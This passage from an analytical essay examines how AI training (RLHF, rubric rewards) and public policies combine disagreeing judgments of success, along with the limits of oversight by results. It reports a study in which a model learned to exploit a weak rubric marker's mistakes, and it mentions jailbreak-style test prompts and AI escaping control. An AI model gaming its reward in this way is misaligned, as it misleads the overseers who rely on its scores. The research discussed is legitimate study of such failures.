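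Larger groups would also make the system more dependent on predicted votes, since people can't read hundreds of drafts. Participants in the Habermas Machine rank only drafts that have already won a simulated election. If the model predicts somebody's preferences incorrectly, perhaps because they write in non-standard English, they may never see a draft they would have preferred. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. *Habermolt* (2026) instead proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives, because reading and writing take up so much of participants' time.

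There is some evidence that simulated groups agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. The AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human ones. The gap was still 34 to 44 percentage points in two follow-up analyses that reduced differences in how the two kinds of group were measured. Consensus in the AI groups also did not indicate whether they were right. The size of the gap may be different for a question about asylum, which, unlike a logic puzzle, may not have a correct answer. Still, the study is a good reason to check simulated agreement against real votes.

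One project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used votes to measure success. AI and human experts helped prepare joint statements, and then every participant voted on every statement, with no AI involved in the count. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains that the final vote was meant to catch errors and bias from the earlier steps. The vote could show whether the peacebuilders on both sides agreed, but not whether other Israelis and Palestinians would.

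## Training language models on raters who disagree

The peacebuilders knew they were voting. People who rate answers for a company that trains language models also cast something like votes, but most of them have probably never seen the formula that combines their ratings.

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. The company uses many of these choices to build a *reward model*, a neural network that scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward comes from what the raters happened to prefer, unlike AlphaGo's, which came from the rules of Go.

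### From choices to a score

Most companies connect choices to scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(X) is the score of answer X, then

chance that a rater picks X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y)))).

When two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of picking either one. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being picked, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 73% of raters pick X over Y and there are no other answers, X ends up one point ahead.

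The formula has the same shape as the one Koster and colleagues used for virtual voters in the investment game, but each of those voters had their own payouts, while this formula uses a single score for all raters. It therefore assumes that all raters are judging quality by the same standard, and that the 27% who picked Y misjudged it. This is reasonable if raters are asked which of two summaries contains fewer mistakes, but less so if they are asked whether a chatbot should joke about religion, because the 27% may have thought carefully and still disagree.

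### When the differences are real

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Every rater always picks the answer they prefer.

| Answer | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, but B gets the highest reward. With A's score set at 0, the best fit gives B 0.31 and C −1.24. By the formula, B should then beat A in 58% of comparisons, but A actually wins 60% of them. No set of scores can match all three results, and B's unanimous wins over C pull B's score above A's.

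The average win rate is known as the *Borda count*, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers in the order of their Borda counts, under these conditions:

- there is an unlimited number of choices to learn from;
- raters are equally likely to see any pair of answers;
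- the reward model can give each answer any score, whatever it gives the others.

Real training meets none of these exactly. A real reward model uses the same network to score every answer, so changing one score changes others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Even then, the fitted model can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers.

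The ranking also depends on which answers raters see. Language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the comparisons include three close paraphrases of A, and raters are indifferent between them and the original. A's average falls to 0.54 and B's to 0.52, so A ranks first even though no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though somebody still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

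Data cleaning can have the same effect. According to the survey, many developers treat split choices as noise and replace them with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. A then wins both its contests and gets the highest reward. Two companies with the same raters and the same answers could therefore train their models towards different answers, depending on whether they clean the data this way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every training objective of this kind amounts to a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one.

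### What the choices leave out

When 60% of raters choose answer A over answer B, B may still be the better answer. If the 60% only slightly prefer A and the other 40% find A useless, B is a sensible compromise. If the 60% badly need A and the 40% could live with it, A is better. The raters make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such choices can always rank answers by their average benefit, however many choices it has.

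The main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point each from the extra reading, while the other 20% gain 10 points each. Including the information helps users by an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80% of them prefer answers without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

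Asking users to rate how much each answer helps them would fix this example if they answered honestly and a point meant the same to each of them. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also note that the Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport. If the 60% in the example with three answers pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

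### How much benefit can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible damage by a training method's *distortion*. This is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could have given users to the average benefit from the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that users could have been twice as well off on average.

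Gölz and colleagues assume that each user values each answer at somewhere between 0 and 1, and that each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number β. When β is large, people nearly always pick the answer they prefer, even if they hardly care, but when β is small, they pick it reliably only if they care a lot. Noisy choices are therefore useful, because we can learn something from them about the strength of preferences. Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time and an unlimited number of users.

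If each user makes a single comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

They also prove that RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number if nothing limits how far training can change the model.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
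|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.0 | 25 |

A small example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 5, and suppose a fifth of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because its supporters choose it nearly every time and the other users reject it only 62% of the time. Comparisons among the other answers are ties, so every pair of answers in the data splits evenly or almost evenly. Yet A has an average value of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

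In practice, companies also limit how far the language model can drift from its earlier version. This makes RLHF's worst case much worse, because its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The reward model fits the comparisons that raters saw most often, and may be wrong about answers they rarely compared. If the limit leaves the language model choosing between two such answers, it can pick the worse one.

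A method called *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, with or without the limit. It compares answers head to head instead of scoring them, and looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat on average.

These are worst cases over every possible population, so they don't show how much users of a real chatbot lose. The measure also defines success as average benefit, so, like the largest-sum rule for the landlord and tenant, it requires a point to be worth the same to everyone. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to every user with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, so distortion gives no reason to prefer either, but people who care about equality would choose the first.

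Collecting a little more data from each rater may help more than using a better formula. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how people's preferences vary, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Separate answers for separate groups

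If the model could tell the two groups of raters apart, it could give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, and everyone would get their first choice. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that trains one model to answer differently depending on the user's groups. The groups can overlap, so one person might be a nurse, a parent and a Spanish speaker. With enough data, the algorithm gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole.

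The researchers tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They gave it one simulated comparison per person and used ratings they had held back to measure how satisfied each group was. On average, the best fixed mixture of coffees for the worst-served group would have satisfied it 8% more than the algorithm did (a distortion of 1.08), compared with 28% more under Nash learning (1.28). This is a clear improvement, but on an easy problem, since one person's coffee doesn't affect anybody else. By contrast, a chatbot that writes a landlord's letter to a tenant could satisfy the landlord and still harm the tenant.

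The developer has to name the groups before training begins, and the model then infers a user's membership from information such as account settings, custom instructions and stored memories. Any group the developer doesn't name gets no guarantee of its own. Small groups also require far more data, since getting equally good results for 1% of users as for the whole population takes roughly 100 times as many comparisons in total. Grouping people helps most when the members of each group want the same thing, so groups based on age or nationality may achieve little if their members disagree.

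Halpern and colleagues report that other developers group raters by their patterns of choices instead of by demographics. This puts people who agree in the same group, but the developer still has to decide how many groups to make. At the extreme, each user gets their own model. According to the survey, this could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

### Protecting the worst-off group

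When a company wants one model for everybody, *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes learning a separate reward for each group. The single model is then trained to maximize the average reward of whichever group has the lowest, with the usual penalty for drifting from the earlier version.

Suppose the 60% value A at 1 and B at 0.1, while the 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. Always giving A produces the highest average, 0.6, but leaves the 40% with nothing. Ignoring the drift penalty, the MaxMin rule would give A about 47% of the time and B about 53%. Each group would then average about 0.53, which is lower overall but leaves neither group badly off.

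This protection depends on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer divides the same raters by language and each group has the same 60–40 split, A gives both groups an average of 0.6. The rule then selects A every time, and the 40% in each group get nothing. The rule can also give a very small group a lot of power if that group is hard to please.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a form of protection that doesn't require anyone to name groups. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, and the range is wide where raters' choices conflict. A cautious developer can judge an answer by the bottom of its range. The researchers trained the model on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, without labels showing which standard each choice reflected. They then tested it on prompts designed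 to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the bottom | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement evidently came from the caution, since the range alone made matters worse. But the conflict here was between two sets of instructions researchers had given raters. When people's values conflict, judging an answer by the bottom of its range comes close to giving a veto to any group that strongly dislikes it. On a political question, every informative answer might face such a veto.

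### Randomising, and showing the split

Nash learning can be unfair to minorities even though it can randomise between answers. It mixes answers when majority preferences form a cycle, as they did for Ada, Bo and Cy. But when one answer beats all the others head to head, and nothing limits how far training changes the model, it gives that answer every time. In the original example it would always give A, and the 40% would never see B.

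A developer could instead have the model give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Halpern and colleagues see this kind of sampling as a way to keep a model's answers varied, which may be valuable in creative work. Few people would want their medical advice chosen at random, though. Sampling would also give a randomly chosen user their favourite answer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if the model always gave A.

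The model could also show both answers and say that raters disagreed. Users could then choose for themselves, and nobody would have to define groups. The developer would need to know where raters disagree, and the reward model with a range of scores gives some indication of this. In one version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all raters judged helpfulness, and 77% when all judged harmlessness. This fell to 53% when the researchers mixed the two, so the model's scores reflected the conflict even though the training data didn't identify it.

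Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers examine such cases before releasing a model. They did not test whether users benefit from hearing about the disagreement. Hearing about it would probably help someone who wants to understand a controversy, but it would be less useful to someone whose AI agent has to book one hotel or send one email.

### Scoring lists written by experts

Raters' choices are only one source of rewards. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right. It can't do that for most medical or legal advice, so developers increasingly use *rubrics*. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines these as explicit sets of criteria for assessing a model's output. Experts write some rubrics, language models write others, and they write some together.

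In a typical scheme, another language model goes through the list and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the reward, which in words is

reward = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / (sum of all weights).

Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for advising the parent to see a doctor that day, 3 for asking how long the fever has lasted, and 2 for not recommending a dose without knowing the child's age. An answer that advises seeing a doctor and recommends no dose, but doesn't ask about the fever, scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. An answer that advises seeing a doctor and asks about the fever, but recommends a dose without knowing the child's age, scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. If the dose criterion were worth 4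 points instead of 2, the first answer would score higher, 0.75 to 0.67. The parent has to act on the answer but has no say in how many points that criterion is worth.

Experts also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied a large test of AI answers to medical questions. In 29,511 cases, at least two physicians had judged whether the same answer met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of them. If they had said yes at random, at the actual rate of 77%, they would have disagreed in about 35%. The criteria had already been chosen, so the 22.5% doesn't include any disagreement about which criteria to use or how much each should count.

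Some of the disagreement was factual. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, so fuller questions might reduce disagreement. Real uncertainty in medical knowledge made no difference. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and medical specialty also explained little. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

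Most of the variation in the physicians' judgments was specific to the case. It could reflect different values, such as how much risk a physician will accept before sending someone to hospital. It could also reflect inconsistency, since a tired physician might judge the same answer differently the next day. Each physician judged each case only once, so we can't distinguish these explanations from the data. Asking physicians to judge some cases again a month later would help distinguish them.

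It also seems hard to warn users when experts would disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as the answer's length and the criterion's wording. Their best attempt scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model on medical and scientific rubrics and used three leading models to check the marking. When a weak model did the marking, the trained model increasingly exploited the marker's mistakes. By the end of the medical training, all three checkers rejected 65% (weighted by importance) of the criteria that the weak marker had newly credited. With a stronger marker, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

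The stronger marker did not solve the whole problem, because judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed the answers as a whole preferred the original one. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content and did not cover these faults enough. All the judges were language models, so we don't know which answers patients or doctors would have preferred.

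### OpenAI's public-input exercise

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In 2025 the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers to prompts where the best behaviour might be a matter of opinion. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

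OpenAI then had its own model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

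The exercise focused mainly on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone", and suggests that it might later offer several defaults reflecting different values. In a separate explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is investing in this kind of public feedback to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

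Starting with shared preferences is a sensible way to find rules that are widely unpopular. But an average agreement of 80% is weak evidence of how content any particular group is. Everyone might agree with the Model Spec on four-fifths of the questions, or four-fifths of people might agree with it on everything while the rest disagree with it on everything. OpenAI has published the participants' responses, so other researchers can check which is closer to the truth.

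## Whose verdict decides, and what oversight by results can still do

OpenAI could record where its participants disagreed, but it still had to decide how its models would behave. Somebody made a similar decision in nearly all of the seven cases.

| Case | Who judged | Did the criterion come before the result? | Whose verdict prevailed | Could the losers appeal or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
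| New York's toll | State and federal officials, researchers, voters | Yes, but drivers never accepted it | The MTA's, in that the toll continues | They could sue, and a federal appeal is pending |
| School start times | School officials and families | Yes, as broad goals | Protesting families' in Boston, officials' in San Francisco | Boston's officials could revise the schedule and try again |
| Donated lungs | The OPTN's Board, its lung committee and HRSA | Yes for each lung, but the Board can change the weights | The Board's | Patients could comment on the rules, but nobody can undo a transplant |
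| Risk scores | ProPublica and Northpointe; Amsterdam's officials and its Participation Council | No for COMPAS, yes in Amsterdam | Neither side's for COMPAS, a city official's in Amsterdam | The council could only advise |
| Negotiating agents | Competition organisers; Anthropic and its employees | Yes in the competition, no in Project Deal | The organisers' in the competition, nobody's in Project Deal | Agents could refuse a deal beforehand |
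| Votes | Players and discussion groups | Yes, the researchers chose it | The majority's | A lottery gave the losing side in the investment game a chance |
| Language models | Raters, and the companies that combine their choices | Companies chose the formula first, but raters used their own standards | The companies' | OpenAI invited public views but kept the decision |

Choosing a criterion in advance rarely prevented a dispute, because the people affected often hadn't agreed to it or couldn't tell what it would mean for them. The entrants in the negotiation competition were the most like Go players, since they chose to take part and had little to lose.

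The verdict of whoever could start or stop the project usually prevailed, whether or not they had the best evidence. Boston's protesters and Amsterdam's Participation Council both objected before seeing any results. The protesters got their way within weeks, while the council waited 20 months before the city stopped the project for a different reason.

Timing also mattered. Boston could drop its timetable before any school had used it, but an appeal over who received a lung can only change the rules for later patients.

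### A contract: Utah's preschool bond

People who disagree about what success is can still settle on a verdict. They can write a criterion into a contract, take a vote, give everyone a veto, trust a fair procedure, publish several verdicts, or let the principal decide. A contract is the most like the rules of Go, because both sides know what will count and neither can change it after seeing the result. A preschool project in Utah shows how well this works when money depends on the result.

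In 2013 Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker agreed to put up $7 million for preschool for low-income children around Salt Lake City. They used a *social impact bond*, in which private investors pay for a public service and get their money back only if it achieves agreed results. According to *Wall Street sees preschool as an investment opportunity when local governments don't* (Spencer, 2018), the school district, the charity United Way, the investors and an evaluator at Utah State University agreed to measure success by the number of at-risk children who avoided special education.

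Dubno, Innocenti and Terpstra, in *Investing in Our Future*, explain how the payments worked.

1. Children took a picture vocabulary test when they entered preschool. Those who scored at least two standard deviations below the national average, as about 3% of all children do, counted as high-risk.
2. The evaluator followed the high-risk children from kindergarten to sixth grade.
3. For each year that a high-risk child did not need special education, the investors received 95% of the extra money the state allots to a child who does. For the first group of children, that extra money was $2,607 a year.

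In the first results, only one of 110 high-risk children used special education in kindergarten. The project's backers, in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Pay for Success Is Working in Utah*, called the project "a resounding success" that had saved schools and governments $281,550 in a year. Goldman received about $260,000.

The Connecticut Education Association's *Corporate Program for Disadvantaged Children Under Fire* reports that the *New York Times* then asked nine early-education specialists to review the programme, and that they found problems with how it measured success. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Researchers Question Success of Utah Social-Impact Bond* (2015), they mainly doubted Utah's claim to have cut special-education placements by 99%, because better-funded preschools had usually cut them by 10% to 20%, and by half at best.

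The weak point was the baseline, which assumed that every high-risk child who stayed out of special education did so because of the preschool. Ellen Peisner-Feinberg of the University of North Carolina called that assumption "kind of ridiculous", according to The Chicago Reporter's *Investors earn max initial payment from Chicago’s social impact bond*. If 30 of the 110 children would have needed special education without preschool, then the preschool kept out 29 and saved about $76,000 (29 × $2,607). The investors would still have received the same payment, because the contract did not account for what would have happened without preschool.

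Crim, a backer who was United Way's president in Salt Lake, replies in *When Solid Data Leads to Action* that local and national experts had checked the method, and that the critics compared Utah's low-income children with children of all incomes. Crim also cites an earlier study of the same preschool model, in which only 11 of the 238 children who scored low enough to count as high-risk had used special education by third grade. But all 238 had attended the preschool, so the study can't show how many would have needed special education without it.

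Dugger says in *A Second* that a programme in Pennsylvania reported a reduction of almost 90%, but he gives no details of the comparison behind it. He also says an experiment was impossible in Utah. Dubno and colleagues explain that the state could not identify children who had missed preschool, so the evaluator had no good comparison group.

Later evidence suggests that the baseline was too high but doesn't prove that the programme was useless. The designers had assumed that 95% of high-risk children would be referred for special education. In a study that Dubno and colleagues cite in support, 74% of three-year-olds with similarly low language scores were later placed in special education. Even that figure may be too high for Utah, since 34% of the children above the cut-off in the same study were also placed.

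Up to second grade, Utah's high-risk children used special education less than the state's low-income children in general, and from third to sixth grade they used it about as much. We might expect children who start so far behind to need it more, so the preschool may have helped, or the vocabulary test may have been poor at predicting who would need special education.

These disagreements are about facts, and Chicago's later bond dealt with much of them by comparing children with similar children who had not attended preschool. Bev Johns, who led a learning-disabilities association in Illinois, still objected. She feared that children would go without services to make the project look good, and she complained that the measure treated special education as "something bad". A better baseline would not resolve her objection, because special education is a good result for some children.

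Dubno and colleagues also write that the real goal was to create preschool places and that the financial model was only a tool. By that standard the bond did very well. It paid for 2,681 children to attend, and by 2023 the state was spending $12 million a year on preschool. Dubno and colleagues do regret having relied on a single measure.

The contract did settle who should be paid, which is useful when investors need an answer, but it did not settle whether the preschool had succeeded. By June 2023 repayments for the first three groups of children were complete, and the investors had reached the maximum return on two of them. Steve Barnett, who directed an early-education institute at Rutgers University, had warned in Education Week (2013), before any results came in, that the projections were inconsistent with the wider evidence. A contract can oblige people to keep making payments based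 on a bad measure even if they did not choose it, as with Utah's taxpayers, who took over most of the repayments in 2014.

### Votes and vetoes

A vote can include people who would never get to negotiate a contract. But it ignores how much each voter stands to lose, and Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a few basic fairness conditions all at once.

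Giving each affected party a veto would allow only Pareto improvements, so no majority could impose a loss on anyone. But very few changes would pass. Suppose each of San Francisco's 133 schools could have vetoed the new start times, and each independently had a 99% chance of accepting them. The chance of all 133 accepting would have been only about 26% (0.99^133). A single veto would have kept the old times, whatever their faults.

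A veto also gives its holder bargaining power. The neighbour who loses $30 from the tenant's drum lessons could demand almost $75, the landlord and tenant's total gain from their contract.

### Fair procedures and agreed policies

People often accept a decision they dislike because they think the procedure was fair. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways in which a procedure can be related to a just result:

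- In *perfect procedural justice*, people have an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that always reaches it. University of Groningen's *Rawls on procedures* gives the example of dividing a cake with a good scale.
- In *imperfect procedural justice*, they have such a standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but some innocent people go to prison.
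- In *pure procedural justice*, they have no independent standard, and the result is just because the procedure was fair. The winner of an honest lottery has a right to the prize for no other reason.

Go is a case of the pure kind, since there is no standard other than the rules for who ought to have won. A lottery would also be a good way to choose between two patients with equal claims to a lung. But Ana's and Ben's claims were not equal, and doctors who want the fewest deaths will judge any ranking by how many patients die under it.

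In policy disputes, each side tends to have its own standard for the right outcome, independent of the procedure. Each therefore sees the procedure as imperfect and asks how often it gets the right answer. A New Jersey commuter might accept Judge Liman's finding that New York followed the law and still think the toll unfair. That acceptance is valuable because it lets people live under decisions they would have voted against. But a fair procedure can still do great harm. The OPTN consulted the public before it adopted the lung score, yet some type O patients missed a transplant because of the faulty simulation.

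The political scientist Charles Lindblom proposed a more practical test in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959). He thought the test of a good policy is whether people agree on it, even if they don't agree on what it is for. University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* contrasts this with the usual test, which asks whether a policy is the best means to an agreed end. Lindblom thought that administrators compare a few policies close to the existing one. An administrator responsible for inflation policy, for example, would rarely list every relevant value in order of importance, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then rate each policy by how well it serves them.

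Boston shows why Lindblom's test is useful. The schedule passed the usual test because the School Committee agreed on the ends and the optimiser found good means to them, but it failed Lindblom's. The clinic's patients could agree to add an evening session to the old hours without agreeing on how much one visit counts against another, and that plan would pass Lindblom's test but fail the usual one.

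Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* gives Lindblom's argument that this method is quicker than ranking every value and ends up serving a fairly broad range of people. But the agreement covers only the people who were asked, as in Utah, where everyone at the table agreed on the bond. As Lindblom recognised, the method also neglects values and options that nobody present raises. It suits small adjustments better than the large changes a very unfair system may need.

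### Several verdicts side by side

New York could report that its toll met the revenue target, missed the target for vehicles entering, and made no clear difference to air quality. It could also print the verdicts of the MTA, the US Department of Transportation and New Jersey side by side. Readers would see where the parties disagree, and officials would not have to pretend that one formula covered everything.

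Max French argues for something similar in Stanford Social Innovation Review. He thinks tying payments to outcome targets encourages people to game the measures and avoid risks. He prefers shared frameworks that allow several valid interpretations of a goal, backed by public opinion and peer pressure instead of payments. French concedes that critics find such frameworks toothless, and that companies and governments have adopted goals in name only.

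Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to AI. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, want a chatbot to tell users when reasonable people disagree with them, instead of downplaying the disagreement. They argue that a model can express every view across all its users while each user hears only their own view repeated.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, say that ordinary training methods fail when objectives conflict, when people with a legitimate stake disagree, or when the model lacks information it needs. They wrote 91 prompts of these kinds and collected 364 answers from four models. Only 13.7% of the answers recognised the difficulty and handled it properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The prompts were artificial and the test was small, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real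 users meet the problem. But they suggest that a model can give a fluent, cautious answer without noticing a disagreement.

A list of verdicts doesn't settle what to do. Someone must still decide whether to have the toll, and a training program still needs a reward for each answer. Each party can also quote the verdict it likes.

### Testing the argument from judging results

The argument for outcome-based oversight starts from the possibility that people will be unable to tell a system's good plans from its bad ones. Disagreement about success doesn't make this less likely, and it had already happened in Go with AlphaGo Zero. But people can sometimes judge a plan even when they can't follow the method that produced it. In Boston, any parent could read the timetable and see a 7:15 start, though nobody could have checked the optimiser's search by hand.

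The argument also assumes that people can observe a plan's effects. They can directly observe only what happened, and to identify the effects they also need to know what would have happened without the plan. Judging the result of a game of Go requires no such comparison. Utah's evaluator knew how many of the 110 children were in special education but couldn't say how many the preschool had kept out of it. Researchers can often find a better comparison, but that may take years, and an AI system could carry out many more plans in the meantime.

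Oversight by results also assumes that recognising a good result takes less skill than producing one. This holds for counting stones, but less reliably for medical advice, where physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the judgments that Borgohain and Mariathas studied, or for Project Deal, where employees rated the weaker agent's deals just as fair as the stronger agent's. Once people know the facts about the clinic, more skill won't help them decide how much an older patient's visit should count.

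The remaining assumption, that the judges share a success criterion, is false in almost every case, but the argument only needs their criteria to give the same verdict on the result being judged. The clinic's new hours changed its score by 70 − 50w. If every patient's weight w is between 0.5 and 1.2, the score rises by between 10 and 45, and they all call the change a success. If some patients set w at 2, the score falls by 30 for them, and the patients disagree about whether the change succeeded. An overseer should therefore find out how much people's weights differ before giving up on a common verdict.

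### Letting the principal decide

When the verdicts differ, the simplest solution is to count only one of them. An AI system would answer to its principal, who would decide whether it had succeeded.

Letting the principal's verdict decide has real advantages. The principal usually knows what they wanted, and other people know whom to hold responsible. A system that overruled its principal for the public good would probably be acting on its developer's idea of the public good. People already accept this arrangement with lawyers, who work for one client while laws and courts protect everybody else.

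The analogy also shows a risk, because a lawyer's opponent has a lawyer too and a judge hears both sides, while the tenant's neighbour may not even know that two agents are negotiating over drum lessons. Smart Check could wrongly send Amsterdam's welfare applicants for investigation, though they weren't its principal. The law may protect them from some harms, but usually only after someone has noticed the harm and has the means to complain.

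LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that nobody can call a system aligned without saying for whom. He uses "principal" more broadly than usual, for both the people who build, use or profit from a system and the people it affects. A system may be well aligned with one group and badly aligned with the other, and he thinks the most serious failures occur when the two groups are different people.

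LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as a system becomes more general and affects more kinds of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which had a narrow goal and few principals. He presents this as a structural claim, not a tested result, but it fits the difference between Go and New York's toll. He wants institutions to keep deciding whose interests count, and affected communities to have ways to contest those decisions. That seems right, but he gives no rule for who should win when a community contests one.

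Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, show that researchers mean different things by alignment. Some mean that a system reliably does what its developers or users want, while others mean that it doesn't worsen harmful trends in society. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers intended, could pass the first standard and fail the second. A third group wants to prevent future AI systems from escaping human control. Jha and colleagues point out that making a system more competent at its user's tasks could increase that danger if the system had harmful goals of its own.

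If people other than the principal should have standing, someone has to specify which people. Bao and colleagues count any group as a legitimate stakeholder if a decision materially affects its welfare, rights, institutional role, authority or obligations. This definition seems too broad to settle who gets a say, since it could include a shop that loses a sale when one person buys a used chair from another.

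Standing can be partial. The neighbour could have a right to advance notice and to compensation for serious noise, without a veto over the rest of the contract. Welfare applicants could have a right to an explanation and an appeal. The principal could then judge success within those limits, but shouldn't set them, since the limits exist to protect other people from the principal.

### What people can judge without a common criterion

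The clinic's patients could check an AI system's predictions together even if they never agreed about the opening hours. One common method takes the square of the difference between the probability a system gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose one system gave an 80% chance that missed appointments would fall below 45 a week, and another gave 30%. They fell to 40, so the penalties are

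(1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49.

Both groups of patients can accept that the first system forecast better. The older patients can add their own questions, such as how many visits people over 75 will lose. Similarly, people could see that the lung simulation had been wrong about type O patients without first settling how much weight blood type should get.

Scoring predictions works less well when the forecaster also carries out the plan, because it can choose plans whose results are easy to predict. For example, it could predict the number of missed appointments perfectly by closing the clinic.

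People can also agree that some results are unacceptable whatever else they achieve. Bao and colleagues object to combining all values into one score, because a high mark on one can hide a serious violation of another. Suppose a company scores answers by 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety. A dangerous answer with 10 for helpfulness and −10 for safety gets 4, which beats the 3.4 for a safer answer with 4 for helpfulness and 2 for safety. Bao and colleagues would first reject answers that break hard limits on safety, legality or privacy, then compare the rest. Inject+Voss would fail any rule against lying to the other side, however good its prices were.

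But people who accept a limit in general may disagree about whether a particular system breaks it. Amsterdam's officials and its Participation Council both believed in citizens' fundamental rights but disagreed about whether scoring every welfare applicant violated those rights.

Finally, everyone can condemn a result when another available result would have been better for all of them. In The Art of the Deal, for example, the chair goes unsold even though both the buyer and the seller could have gained from a deal. Such failures are rarer when more people are involved. In a city the size of New York, almost any change to the toll would benefit someone.

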